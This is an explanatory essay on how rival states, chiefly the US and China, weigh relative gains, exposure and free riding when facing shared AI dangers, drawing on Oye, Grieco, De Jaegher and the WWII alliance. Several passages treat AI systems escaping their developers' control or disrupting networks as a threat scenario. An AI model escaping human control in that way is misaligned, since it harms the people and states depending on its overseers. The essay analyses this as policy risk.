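# Relative gains and unequal exposure when rival states face a shared AI danger

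## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both countries kept competing for the lead in AI. That same month President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

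Scholars of international relations have long argued about how rivals behave in this position. They have paid particular attention to the possibility that a state will turn down an agreement that would benefit it because the agreement would benefit its rival more. A shared danger is supposed to make states less concerned with this comparison, since a state that fears for its own survival has little reason to care who gains most from averting the danger. But rivals rarely face a danger on equal terms. One may stand to lose more than the other, and one may be doing more to cause the danger. For AI, it is an open question whether these inequalities would lead states to compare their gains again.

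### Anarchy and the prisoner's dilemma

When political scientists say that states live in anarchy, they mean that no authority above states holds them to their promises, as a court holds two companies to a contract. The word does not imply disorder. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, observed that states under anarchy have entered arms races and trade wars but also agreed to arms control and tariff truces, so anarchy alone cannot explain why cooperation fails. Oye looked instead at three circumstances that vary from case to case: what each side stands to get from each outcome, whether the parties expect to deal with each other again, and how many parties there are.

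The standard model of the difficulty is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in a major crime but can prove only a minor charge. If both stay silent, both get a light sentence. If one informs on the other, the informer goes free and the silent one gets a heavy sentence. If both inform, both get a moderate one. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

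In the AI version, two states, A and B, take the place of the suspects. Each must decide whether to hold back from a dangerous line of AI development or press on with it. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A presses on** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by pressing on and only 3 by holding back. If B presses on, A gets 2 by pressing on and 1 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs. So both press on and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. A promise to hold back changes nothing if nobody can enforce it.

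A shared danger can change the payoffs in the table. Suppose the risk of pressing on alone cuts the payoff for doing so from 4 to 2.5. Each state would now rather hold back if the other does too. Oye calls this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters surround a stag and will all eat well if everyone stays in place, but a hunter who expects someone else to run off after a rabbit does better to chase one too. A state in a stag hunt doesn't want to cheat, but it may still press on because it doubts that the other will hold back.

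There may also be no bargain to reach. If at least one government prefers both racing to both holding back, the two are in what Oye calls Deadlock, and they have not missed an opportunity to cooperate. Oye, following the political scientist Harrison Wagner, advises checking for Deadlock before asking why states failed to act on a common interest. This is good advice for AI, because a government that thinks the danger is small and the prize enormous may refuse every limit on offer, and better inspections would not change its mind.

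### Absolute and relative gains

A state's absolute gain is how much better off it is with an agreement than without one. Its relative gain is how much more or less it gains than its partner. In the table, an agreement that both sides keep raises each from 2 to 3, so each has an absolute gain of 1 and a relative gain of zero.

Suppose instead that the agreement would leave A with 3 and B with 6. A still gains 1, but B gains 4, so A's relative gain is minus 3. A will sign if it looks only at its own returns, but it may refuse if it worries about what B might do with the extra strength, even if it fully trusts B to keep its word.

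Grieco's *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) criticizes liberal institutionalism, the view that self-interested states can cooperate without a world government when institutions supply information and make cheating costly. Institutionalists treated broken promises as the main problem. Grieco is a realist, and realists hold that states must attend to power and survival because they have no protector. His central objection was that institutionalists had left out the gap between partners' gains. In his formula, k is the weight a state gives to that gap. As partial support, he quotes in a note the institutionalist Arthur Stein, who acknowledges that his own theory assumes actors who focus on their own returns.

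### Public goods and free riding

A public good is a benefit that nobody can withhold from others and that does not shrink as more people enjoy it. Evonomics' *The free rider problem* gives the example of a fireworks display, which everyone nearby can watch without leaving less for anyone else. A lower chance of an AI catastrophe is also a public good. If restraint by American companies makes a disaster less likely, people in China are safer too, even if their government has given up nothing.

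Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. According to *The Free Rider Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the temptation arises when each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member loses more by contributing than it gains from its own contribution, and its decision has little effect on whether the others contribute. If enough members reason this way, nobody produces the good.

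The last of those conditions fits the United States and China badly. Each watches the other closely, and either could undo most of what the other's restraint achieved. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry goes further, arguing that where there are only two parties, and they can coordinate to act together, there can be no free rider unless one of them is in effect altruistic. The conditions are a much better fit for the many other countries that would benefit from a safer AI industry.

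Parties can contribute by putting in resources, as volunteers do when they join an army, or by restraining themselves, as factories do when they cut pollution. A country that leaves others to pay for safety research saves some money, but one that leaves others to slow down their AI development also gains ground on them. Free riding on others' restraint is therefore hard to tell apart in practice from seeking relative gains.

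### Three reasons for refusing a deal that would help both sides

The reasons are still different, and everyday cases show how.

One obstacle to cooperation is fear that the partner will cheat. For example, a buyer finds a secondhand bicycle that a stranger in another city is selling online. Both want the sale, but the buyer will not pay until the bicycle arrives and the seller will not ship it until the buyer pays, so the sale falls through.

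A state may also fear that its partner will gain more from cooperating. Suppose two bakeries on the same street could share a delivery van, which would save the first $200 a month and the second $1,000. The owner of the first declines because she expects her competitor to spend his savings on undercutting her prices, even though she trusts him to pay his share of the fuel.

The remaining reason is hope that the partner will take on the burden. David Hume, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described neighbors who own a wet meadow in common and would all profit from draining it. Two neighbors can manage it because each sees that the project will end if he fails to do his part, but a thousand cannot because each "seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expense".

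If an inspector saw everything and everyone believed the inspector's reports, the bicycle sale would go through. The bakery owner would still refuse, but a side payment might change her mind. A side payment is money, technology or a concession that one partner gives the other to even out an agreement. The reluctant meadow owner has broken no promise, so the inspector would have nothing to report about him. The meadow owner might pay if the others refused to start digging until he did.

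All three look the same to an observer, who sees only a government that declines to sign. The government's stated reasons don't help much, because complaining about weak inspection sounds more respectable than admitting that it hopes the other side will bear the burden. A refusal alone is therefore weak evidence for any theory of why states refuse. Better evidence comes from what happens when one obstacle is removed and the others remain.

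### Exposure and responsibility

Exposure is how much a state expects to lose if the danger comes about. Responsibility is how much a state's own conduct adds to the danger, whether or not the state is to blame.

Exposure affects how much each state gains from an agreement. Say there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would cost A 100 and B 40, and an agreement would halve that chance. A's expected loss falls from 10 to 5 and B's from 4 to 2, so A gains 5 and B gains 2, only because A was in more danger to begin with. B could read this as A gaining 3 more than it did, or as A reducing a weakness that still leaves it expecting to lose more than B. Much of the dispute over unequal exposure is about which reading governments adopt.

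Responsibility for the danger affects how much each state has to give up. If B's companies do most of the dangerous work, B has to do most of the stopping. Suppose B loses 3 by stopping and gains 2 in added safety. It is then worse off by 1, so it will refuse even if it doesn't care how it fares relative to A. The two states together would still gain 4, so A could offer B a side payment large enough to get it to agree.

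Such a payment is impossible when the people who cause a harm and the people who suffer it have nothing to trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives climate change as an example. Among nations that last for centuries, it is a free rider problem, because all of them end up worse off if none cuts its emissions. Among individuals, the old and rich produce the emissions, while the harm falls mainly on the young and on poor people not yet born. Those who would have to cut back would gain little from it, and the entry describes this as worse than a collective action problem. Two states that both fear AI are not in that position, but they come closer to it as the danger falls less on the state responsible for it.

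### Which AI danger

How far apart they drift depends on the danger, and the phrase "AI risk" covers several.

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' wishes in a way they cannot stop. Analysts who spoke to ABC News said that an extinction event would devastate China and the United States along with everyone else, though they disagreed about how likely that was. Exposure in that extreme case would be about as equal as possible, but it would be less equal in milder ones. For example, a system that escaped its developers and disrupted computer networks would do the most harm where banks, hospitals and power companies relied on those networks most. Responsibility lies largely with the few states that host the most advanced developers.

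Misuse by third parties covers terrorists, criminals and others who use an AI system to cause harm. The same analysts said that terrorist attacks using AI could endanger both countries, but each country's exposure depends on whether attackers choose it as a target and how well it has prepared. The attackers may also have obtained their system from a company in a country they don't intend to attack, in which case responsibility and exposure fall in different countries.

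Accidents in the military use of AI threaten fewer states. An automated warning system might mistake an exercise for an attack, or an autonomous vessel might fire on a ship it has misidentified. The states most exposed are those whose forces operate close to each other, along with their neighbors. Those rival forces also create most of the danger. Because the two rivals get much of the benefit of preventing an accident, neither can easily leave the work to others. Fear of cheating is a bigger problem, because neither military will readily let the other examine its software.

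### Four positions

Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both governments have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both have also said AI is valuable for global competition. Theorists disagree about what happens when states have such conflicting motives.

The common-threat hypothesis is that rivals cooperate when a danger threatens them both, and that if the danger is large enough, how they divide the gains from cooperation matters little. Realists such as Grieco argue that states still compare gains, because a partner that comes out stronger may later become a more dangerous enemy. A third view is that states compare gains only in some circumstances, especially when there are few rivals and one of them could turn a lead into a threat. A fourth view is that the real obstacle is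 free riding, in which governments agree that the danger is worth preventing but each waits for another to do the work of preventing it.

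## The case that a common danger overrides rivalry

Under the common-threat hypothesis, rivals may still dislike each other, compete, and prepare for the day when the danger has passed. It would count against the hypothesis if two governments agreed that a danger could ruin them and had a workable agreement available, but one rejected it because the other would gain more from it.

### From Simmel to Walt

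In *The Sociology of Conflict*, the German sociologist Georg Simmel (1904) pointed out that even bitter enemies join forces against a third party. The Greeks united against Persia and separated again once the Persians were gone. Simmel argued that the more the partners differ, the fewer interests they share, until only self-preservation is left. He therefore expected most such coalitions to be defensive.

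Simmel also thought that a lasting threat held independent units together better than open fighting did. His example was the Achaean League, a federation of Greek cities whose many enemies were all busy elsewhere at the time. Units with no ruler above them, he wrote, "fall apart if no common sense of danger forces them together". States under anarchy have no ruler above them, and an AI catastrophe that governments feared for years but did not suffer would be a lasting threat of the kind he described.

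The American sociologist Lewis Coser (1956), in *The Functions of Social Conflict*, agreed that conflict with some parties creates coalitions among others, including parties that had been hostile to each other. But according to Levy (2017), in *Domestic Politics and War*, Coser held that an outside threat unites a group only if the group already has some minimal cohesion and people generally see the threat as a danger to the whole group, not just part of it. Otherwise the outside conflict sets members against each other and may break the group up.

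Both conditions pose problems for the United States and China. The two states have little cohesion to start with, and the condition about who is menaced concerns their exposure. Levy complains that researchers who cite Coser usually forget these qualifications, and that nobody can test the claim without specifying how much internal conflict is too much. The political scientist Arthur Stein reviewed research from four disciplines in *Conflict and Cohesion* (1976) and concluded that the claim is easy to illustrate but not uniformly true. More encouragingly, SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, reports that many studies have found that hostile groups start to like each other when they face a common enemy. But liking may matter less to governments, which have to answer for what happens if the other side's goodwill runs out.

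Stephen Walt, an American political scientist, applied similar reasoning to alliances in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argued that states band together against whichever state is most threatening, rather than whichever is strongest, as earlier theorists had held. How threatening a state is depends, in his account, on its total resources, how close it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive it seems. His theory explained why so many countries sided with the United States in the Cold War even though it was richer than the Soviet Union.

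If Walt is right, two rivals will combine against an outside danger only when each considers it a greater threat than the other state. An AI system acting on its own has no territory, and nobody can easily read its intentions. Washington and Beijing know much more about each other's forces and past conduct than they do about such a system. A government could take the AI danger seriously and still rank its rival as the greater threat.

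### How a shared danger changes what each side wants

In *Common-Enemy Effects* (2021), the economist Kris De Jaegher defines the common-enemy effect as an increase in cooperation that comes from facing a common enemy, which may be a person, a group or nature. One explanation he reviews is that the threat makes each player's effort more critical.

Two farmers live behind the same river embankment and are suing each other over a boundary. In a dry year, either can neglect their stretch of the embankment with little risk, but when the river rises, a gap in either stretch will flood both farms. Each farmer who repairs their own stretch also protects the other, whether or not they mean to. If one farmer's shovel breaks, the other has a good reason to lend them one, even though the lawsuit continues.

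When an organism protects its neighbor in the course of protecting itself, that is an example of by-product mutualism, which requires neither generosity nor the return of a favor. *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies* (De Jaegher, 2017) describes the hypothesis that organisms cooperate in this way when their environment is harsh enough. A state that keeps control of its own AI systems would protect its rival in the same way.

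The equivalent of lending the shovel is harder with AI. Each state would want its rival to be able to control AI systems, but not to build stronger ones. A method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably may help the rival do both, which again raises Grieco's question about what a partner will do with its gains.

Fighting a common enemy also uses up resources that rivals might have spent on fighting each other. Münster and Staal (2011) model this in *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside*. Each person belongs to a group and divides a fixed amount of effort among production, fighting other groups and fighting members of their own group over shares. In an example with simple parameter values, there are two groups of two people, and each person has one unit of effort. If the groups leave each other alone, people spend on average half a unit on production and half on infighting.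 If each group first commits half a unit per person to fighting the other group, its members put the other half into production, so output stays the same but the infighting stops.

Infighting stops because people with little effort left gain more from adding to the total than from grabbing a larger share of it. But in the model, it returns under conditions much like anarchy, when property within the group is insecure and the group's institutions are too weak to enforce a joint decision about the outside fight. Even without this exception, the mechanism may not carry over to AI. Governments that hold back from dangerous AI development free up money and engineers to compete elsewhere, rather than spending those resources on a common enemy.

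### When a harsher danger makes cooperation less likely

Rival states cooperate more as a shared danger grows, if the only change is that a disaster would do more damage. They may not if the danger also becomes harder to prevent.

Suppose each of two states would lose 100 in a disaster, and a state gives up 5 by holding back from the activity that causes it. The table shows three invented dangers. The last two columns show how much a state reduces its own expected loss by holding back, before subtracting the 5 it gives up.

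| Danger | Chance of disaster if neither holds back | If one does | If both do | Benefit of holding back alone | Benefit of holding back when the other does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 12% | 4% | 8 | 8 |
| Harsher | 30% | 28% | 14% | 2 | 14 |
| Harshest | 40% | 39% | 37% | 1 | 2 |

Against the mild danger, each state holds back whatever the other does, because it gains 8 from restraint and gives up only 5. Against the harsher danger, a state that holds back alone gains only 2 for the 5 it gives up, so it will hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 25 percent chance that the other will too. Two very distrustful states would therefore cooperate against the mild danger but not the harsher one, although joint restraint would cut the chance of disaster by 16 percentage points in both cases. Against the harshest danger, neither state ever holds back, because even joint restraint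 achieves very little.

De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), in *Collective action and the common enemy effect*, compared an intelligent attacker, which chooses its targets, with a natural threat. They found that the attacker's intelligence matters only if the defenders act first and visibly, leaving anyone without defenses exposed, and the attacker cannot commit to attacking at random. Even then, whether joint defense becomes more likely depends on the details of the game. Terrorists looking for the country least prepared for an AI-assisted attack resemble the intelligent attacker, but a laboratory accident does not.

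A common enemy may also persuade players to keep up connections that would otherwise be too expensive. In *Network disruption and the common-enemy effect*, Hoyer and De Jaegher (2023) found that when links are costly, an enemy who can disrupt a network may make an efficient network stable when it otherwise would not be. This gives some support to the idea that rivals will pay for a hotline in dangerous times, though players in the model care only about their own benefits from the network, not about who benefits more.

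### The alliance against Germany, 1941–45

The main example for the common-threat hypothesis is the alliance of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The alliance supports the hypothesis well, but not completely.

Exposure had a lot to do with when Britain and the Soviet Union became allies. In August 1939 Stalin signed a nonaggression pact with Hitler, and for most of the next two years the Soviet Union supplied Germany with grain and oil while Britain was at war with Germany. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941. Churchill, who had pressed for intervention against the Bolsheviks after the First World War, promised the Soviets help that evening. Within three weeks the two governments had agreed to assist each other and not to make a separate peace. This sequence closely fits Coser's condition that the threat menace the whole group, since the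 Soviet Union joined the fight against Germany only after it was attacked itself.

Some Americans wanted to compare gains even then. Senator Harry Truman suggested helping whichever of Germany and the Soviet Union was losing, so that they would kill as many of each other as possible. Roosevelt's government instead sent the Soviet Union about $11 billion in aid, including some 400,000 trucks and jeeps. It armed a state whose system it opposed, because German troops fighting in the east could not fight elsewhere.

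The Soviet Union did most of the fighting on land. About three-quarters of German military deaths came on the Eastern Front. Around 27 million Soviet soldiers and civilians died in the war, while Britain and the United States each lost somewhat under half a million people. Stalin first asked Churchill to open a second front in France in July 1941. In June 1942 the Allies announced a "full understanding" on the urgency of opening one that year, although Churchill privately told the Soviet foreign minister that he could make no promise. The Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944, almost three years after Stalin's first request.

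Stalin suspected his allies of delaying the invasion of France to let the Red Army take the losses. The delay also had ordinary military causes. The Allies were short of landing craft, and they lost more than half of the troops they landed in a raid on the French port of Dieppe in August 1942. The American army's leaders had wanted to invade earlier than Churchill did, which makes a common Western plan to exhaust the Soviet Union unlikely. The quarrel did not end the alliance. The Soviet Union was the most exposed of the three allies and had the strongest grievance, but it also had the most to lose by giving up.

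The allies were much less willing to share the atomic bomb. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised not to pass information about it to anyone else without each other's consent. The physicist Niels Bohr urged them to tell Moscow about the project before the bomb was ready, hoping to prevent an arms race. In September 1944 they rejected the idea and ordered precautions to stop Bohr leaking anything to the Russians. Truman, by then president, mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin only in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered. Stalin already knew, because the project had leaked key information to the Soviet Union, as *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes.

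The Americans were wary even of the British. Early in 1943 they restricted the exchange of atomic information, partly because they suspected that Britain wanted it for its postwar industry. Churchill got the exchange restored at Quebec, where he gave up any claim to commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. This is one of the clearest cases of an ally making a concession to settle a dispute over relative gains.

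The common enemy made the Western Allies willing to strengthen the Soviet Union, but mainly in ways that would help defeat Germany. They sent trucks, which wore out during the war, but withheld the knowledge of how to build an atomic bomb, which Moscow did not need to defeat Hitler and would still have had afterward. Most of what states might share about AI is also knowledge, and much of it would keep its value after any particular danger had passed.

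The AI case also differs because Germany was an outside enemy. Its opponents could reduce the danger by building up their armies, and each wanted the others' armies to be strong. Much of the danger from AI comes from the rivals' own programs, so they would have to restrain those programs to reduce it.

### Why racing to superintelligence might be self-defeating

Supporters of cooperation on AI often accept that the rivalry will continue. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a security policy center in Geneva, lists four dangers that very different governments fear: AI-driven cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape their operators' control. It predicts that the powers will keep fighting over chips and capital, but argues for cooperation because some outcomes would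 be "catastrophic for all of them simultaneously". Its evidence is mainly laws and safety frameworks that countries adopted separately. This is good evidence that governments have similar fears, but it shows little about whether any of them would give up a lead.

In a more ambitious argument, Katzke and Futerman start from the belief of race advocates that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that a state that believes all this should not want to race.

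If superintelligence could cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The leading state could escape this risk if the rival did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. It could try to hide the project, but Katzke and Futerman think the data centers would be too large to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but that would mean a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Better security against spies would not solve the problem, since a rival that could not steal the technology would have more reason to attack the project.

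A state that avoided war would then have to keep control of the AI system it built. A system able to defeat a superpower's military would be a deadly threat if it escaped control. To give a decisive advantage, it would probably also have to improve very fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even a controlled system would give enormous power to the few people running it, which Katzke and Futerman regard as a threat to the democracy that American advocates of racing want to protect.

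They conclude that the rivals are in a trust dilemma, which is another name for Oye's stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state would do better to hold back if it thought there was more than a one in nine chance that its rival would too. They therefore think inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

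But one of their own examples shows that fear of extinction is not enough by itself to make a state hold back, even when extinction would be equally bad for everyone. The decision also depends on what the state expects its rival to do. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 percent risk that China will build it. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as human extinction, it will go ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20. If an agreement cut the chance of China building it to 5 percent, the same government would hold back.

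The model gives both states the same payoffs, so it assumes that they have equally much to lose from racing, but the argument around it does not quite fit this assumption. The end of liberal democracy would be a loss for the United States but not for the Chinese government, which is not a liberal democracy. A preemptive attack would mainly hit whichever state was ahead. If these dangers are real, racing is worse for a democracy that is ahead than for an authoritarian state that is behind, so showing that the United States should hold back does not show that China should.

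### Turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma they think advocates of racing have in mind, then change one kind of payoff at a time. Each row below gives one state's payoffs, and the other state's are the same.

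| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | This state races alone | This state holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the winner's prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The payoff when both race falls from 2 to 1 because a race makes several catastrophes more likely, including loss of control, misuse and nuclear war. Technical research would not prevent all of them. Preventing some requires laws and diplomacy, which take time that states would not have in a race. A race would also make the technical research less useful, since finding out that a system is dangerous helps little if nobody can stop building it.

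The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain enough of an advantage to dominate everyone else. Its lead might be too small, and rivals could steal the technology or sabotage the project. In the last row, the payoff when both hold back rises from 3 to 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation would lower the remaining risks and could also make war less likely. They think deterring a rival from racing might help as well, but are unsure whether it would be worth the risk of escalation.

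Even after the risks of a race are counted, racing is the better choice whatever the other state does. When the prize also shrinks, a state that expects its rival to hold back gets 3 either way, but it still does better by racing if the rival races, so any doubt about the rival would tip it toward racing. The last row is the only one in which holding back is the better reply to a rival that holds back. The danger of a race therefore changes the game only when combined with a smaller prize and cooperation that works well enough to be worth having.

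Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment and the number of leading models that anyone could download. President Trump's remark in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins" makes it harder to believe that both sides think there is no race, though the remark alone does not show that the United States has begun a crash program.

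They warn readers to consider only the order of the payoffs, not their size, but identical payoffs also give both states the same order. This assumes that neither government is so much less exposed or worried than the other that it ranks the outcomes differently. Suppose one of them doubts the danger and values racing alone at 6. It will race even if it is sure that the other would hold back. The other still fears the danger and would have preferred an agreement, but it now gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races too.

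## The case that states still compare gains

In both of those games, the two states gain equally when both hold back, so neither has a reason to worry about how well the other does. Grieco's objection to liberal institutionalism is about agreements that benefit one side more, even if both sides would keep to them.

### What the institutionalists claimed

Earlier liberals argued that states were losing power to international organizations and multinational companies, and that governments had come to care more about prosperity than security. The scholars Grieco criticized gave up most of these claims and accepted that states were still the main actors and pursued their own interests under anarchy. Robert Keohane, quoted in Grieco's notes to *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, aimed in *After Hegemony* (1984) to show that realists were too pessimistic even "on the basis of their own assumptions."

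The institutionalists' case rested largely on repetition. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) studied prisoner's dilemmas that the same players face repeatedly. Suppose two states get 3 each in every round when both hold back and 2 each when both press on, and a state that cheats gets 4 once. If the other state then stops cooperating for good, the cheater gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. A state that values each round half as much as the one before counts those losses as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, or 1 in total, so cheating only breaks even. A more patient state does better by keeping its word. Institutions help by having the same governments meet repeatedly, making agreements easier to negotiate and organizing punishment for cheating.

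The discussion so far concerns cheating. Keohane assumed that a state neither gains nor loses simply because another state does. Axelrod advised players in a repeated game not to be envious, since they usually do well only if the other player does well too. That is good advice when points have no use outside the game, but a state can spend its gains on weapons.

### Why a realist worries about an honest partner

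Grieco thought the institutionalists had narrowed the realist assumption of anarchy without noticing. They took it to mean only that nobody enforces promises. For realists, it also means that nobody protects a state from attack, so a state has to consider what its partner could do in ten years with the gains it makes now, perhaps under a different government.

He called states "defensive positionalists". They are positional because they judge an agreement by how it affects their standing relative to others, and defensive because they care more about not falling behind than about getting ahead. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout 1992) quotes him as saying that their basic goal is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities".

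Grieco drew different predictions from this about which agreements would succeed.

| Feature of the agreement | Institutionalists expect | Grieco expects |
|---|---|---|
| It will last a long time | More cooperation, because a cheat has more to lose | Little help if one side keeps gaining more |
| It has few members | More cooperation, because members can negotiate easily and watch each other | Less cooperation, because with more partners the gains are less likely to be lopsided |
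| Its economic benefits also help the military | More cooperation, because the total benefit is larger | Less cooperation, because a gap is more dangerous |

An AI agreement between the United States and China would have two members, and AI has obvious military uses. Institutionalists would therefore be fairly optimistic about it, while Grieco would be pessimistic.

### The formula

Grieco wrote the value that a state puts on an agreement as

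U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's and k is its sensitivity to gaps. (This W has nothing to do with the winner's advantage, which models of an AI race also write as W.) An institutionalist's state has a k of zero, so it cares only about V.

A deal might be worth 4 to one state and 7 to its partner, a gap of 3. If k, the weight the state gives the gap, is 0.5, it values the deal at 4 − 1.5, or 2.5, and signs. If k is 2, it values the deal at 4 − 6, or −2, and refuses. It stops accepting at k = 4/3, where the penalty for the gap equals its payoff. In general, a state signs only if its payoff is more than k/(1 + k) of its partner's, which is half when k is 1 and two-thirds when k is 2.

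A high enough k turns a prisoner's dilemma into Oye's Deadlock. In the earlier example, where A gains 1 and B gains 4 from an agreement, A prefers no agreement once its k is above 1/3. Inspectors cannot solve this problem. Repeated play, Axelrod's solution, cannot solve it either, because each round adds another gap of 3.

Some results of the formula are harder to reconcile with Grieco's description of states as defensive. A gap in a state's own favor raises U by as much as an equal gap against it lowers U. A state with a k of 2 would accept a loss of 1 to inflict a loss of 3 on its rival, since −1 + 2 × 2 = 3. Governments sometimes behave like this. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, accepting lost revenue for American chip makers in the hope of holding China back by more.

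Lieshout noticed that the formula is also weaker than Grieco's prose. Grieco wrote that a state will turn down a deal if it expects its partner to gain more. But in Lieshout's example, a state with a k of 0.7 still signs a deal that gives it 25 and its partner 60, because 25 − 0.7 × 35 leaves 0.5. Under the formula, a gap makes agreement harder, and Grieco's stronger statement holds only when k is large.

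### What a shared danger does to the sum

Lieshout's more important complaint was that Grieco neglected what happens if a state refuses to cooperate. He argued that a state will join an alliance even if it hates that its ally will gain far more, when the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy. He compared this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver may swerve and let the other win because a collision would be worse.

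The formula can account for this objection if V and W include the benefit of avoiding the disaster. Suppose the deal worth 4 and 7 also averts a disaster, and averting it is worth 10 to each state.

| Sensitivity to gaps (k) | Value of the original deal | Value if it also averts the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 4/3 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 5 | −11 | −1 |

The gap is still 3 and the state dislikes it as much as before, but it now signs unless its k is above about 4.7. A common danger can therefore produce cooperation without making states care less about relative gains, as long as averting it benefits both about equally. If the partner has more to lose from the danger, averting it also widens the gap.

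Lieshout's endangered state also faces an unusually easy decision, because it is certain to be destroyed if it refuses. Governments disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and an agreement might reduce the chance only slightly. The amount added to each payoff could then be much smaller than 10, and a moderately sensitive state would refuse after all.

### When sensitivity rises

Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies, because today's friend may become an enemy. He expected it to be higher when the partner is a long-term adversary, when the issue concerns security rather than prosperity, and when the state's own relative power is declining. It also rises when a state can easily turn the payoffs into capabilities, and when those capabilities are useful in other areas. He expected it to be lower inside a security community, a group of states that no longer expect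 to fight each other. Grieco put no numbers on k, so one can use his theory to rank situations but not to predict whether a particular deal will fail.

These conditions do not include a common adversary, although Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of anonymous study notes on Grieco's later book, states that k is lower "among long-term allies facing a common enemy". That claim covers only long-term allies, which the United States and the Soviet Union were not in 1941 and the United States and China are not today.

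### The evidence from trade

Grieco tested his argument in *Cooperation among Nations* (1990). The Tokyo Round, a trade agreement that governments negotiated from 1973 to 1979, included six codes on non-tariff barriers, which are rules, such as product standards and import licenses, that can keep foreign goods out without taxing them. Grieco used unpublished archival material to study how the United States and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, carried out the codes between 1980 and 1987. He examined whether they followed the codes, how they settled disputes and whether they developed the codes further.

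This was a hard test for a realist, because the two sides were mostly military allies facing the Soviet Union and the subject was trade. By Grieco's own conditions, they should have cared little about gaps in gains.

According to Knowt's notes, the codes on customs valuation and import licensing worked well, as did the rules on countervailing duties (extra duties on subsidized imports). The codes on technical standards, government purchasing and dumping (selling goods abroad below their normal price) had middling results, and the rules on subsidies worked badly.

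The conditions that institutionalists emphasize did not explain this pattern. The committees on subsidies and government purchasing met most often, yet they were among the least effective. The purchasing code had the fewest members but only mixed success. As many advanced democracies joined the subsidies code as the customs valuation code. The Community's view of who was gaining more fitted the results better. For example, the Community refused to extend the purchasing code to state-owned enterprises. The United States had fewer of these, so American firms would have gained far more new customers in Europe than European firms would have gained in America.

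A dispute over dumping is a clearer example. Canada, Australia and Argentina blocked an agreement to close a loophole because it would have let the United States and the European Community keep systems that everyone else would be barred from creating. They preferred weak rules for everyone. Countries that are behind in AI could object to a freeze on development at its current level for the same reason.

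The subsidy case is much weaker evidence than it first appears, because the Community expected American gains to come directly at the expense of European farmers and export earnings. A state that expects to lose outright will refuse whether or not it compares gains, so we can't infer anything about k from this failure. In the dispute over state-owned enterprises, the Community may instead have been holding out for better terms. A government that wants a bigger share for its own sake will make the same demands as one that fears a stronger partner.

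States can also compare themselves with one another when none of them fears an attack. The European Community would not count value-added tax when valuing government contracts, because its members taxed at different rates and counting it would have made some open more of their markets than others. Fairness and domestic politics explain this comparison of burdens better than any fear that one member would use its advantage to attack another. Grieco's cases show that governments care about gaps between states, but they are weaker evidence that fear for security is the reason.

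### Fighter jets, satellites and television

In *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), the American political scientist Michael Mastanduno looked for the same behavior in the US response to Japan's support for its high-technology industries. Japan relied on American military protection, but its companies were overtaking American ones in several industries.

In 1989 the Bush administration reopened an agreement with Japan to develop a fighter aircraft, the FSX. Critics feared that the project would teach Japanese firms enough to compete with American aircraft makers. The revised terms guaranteed American companies about 40 percent of the production work and restricted Japan's access to sensitive software. The administration also pressed Japan to let foreign firms compete for government satellite contracts. But it refused to give American industry large-scale support in high-definition television,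 even though many in Congress and industry feared Japanese dominance there too.

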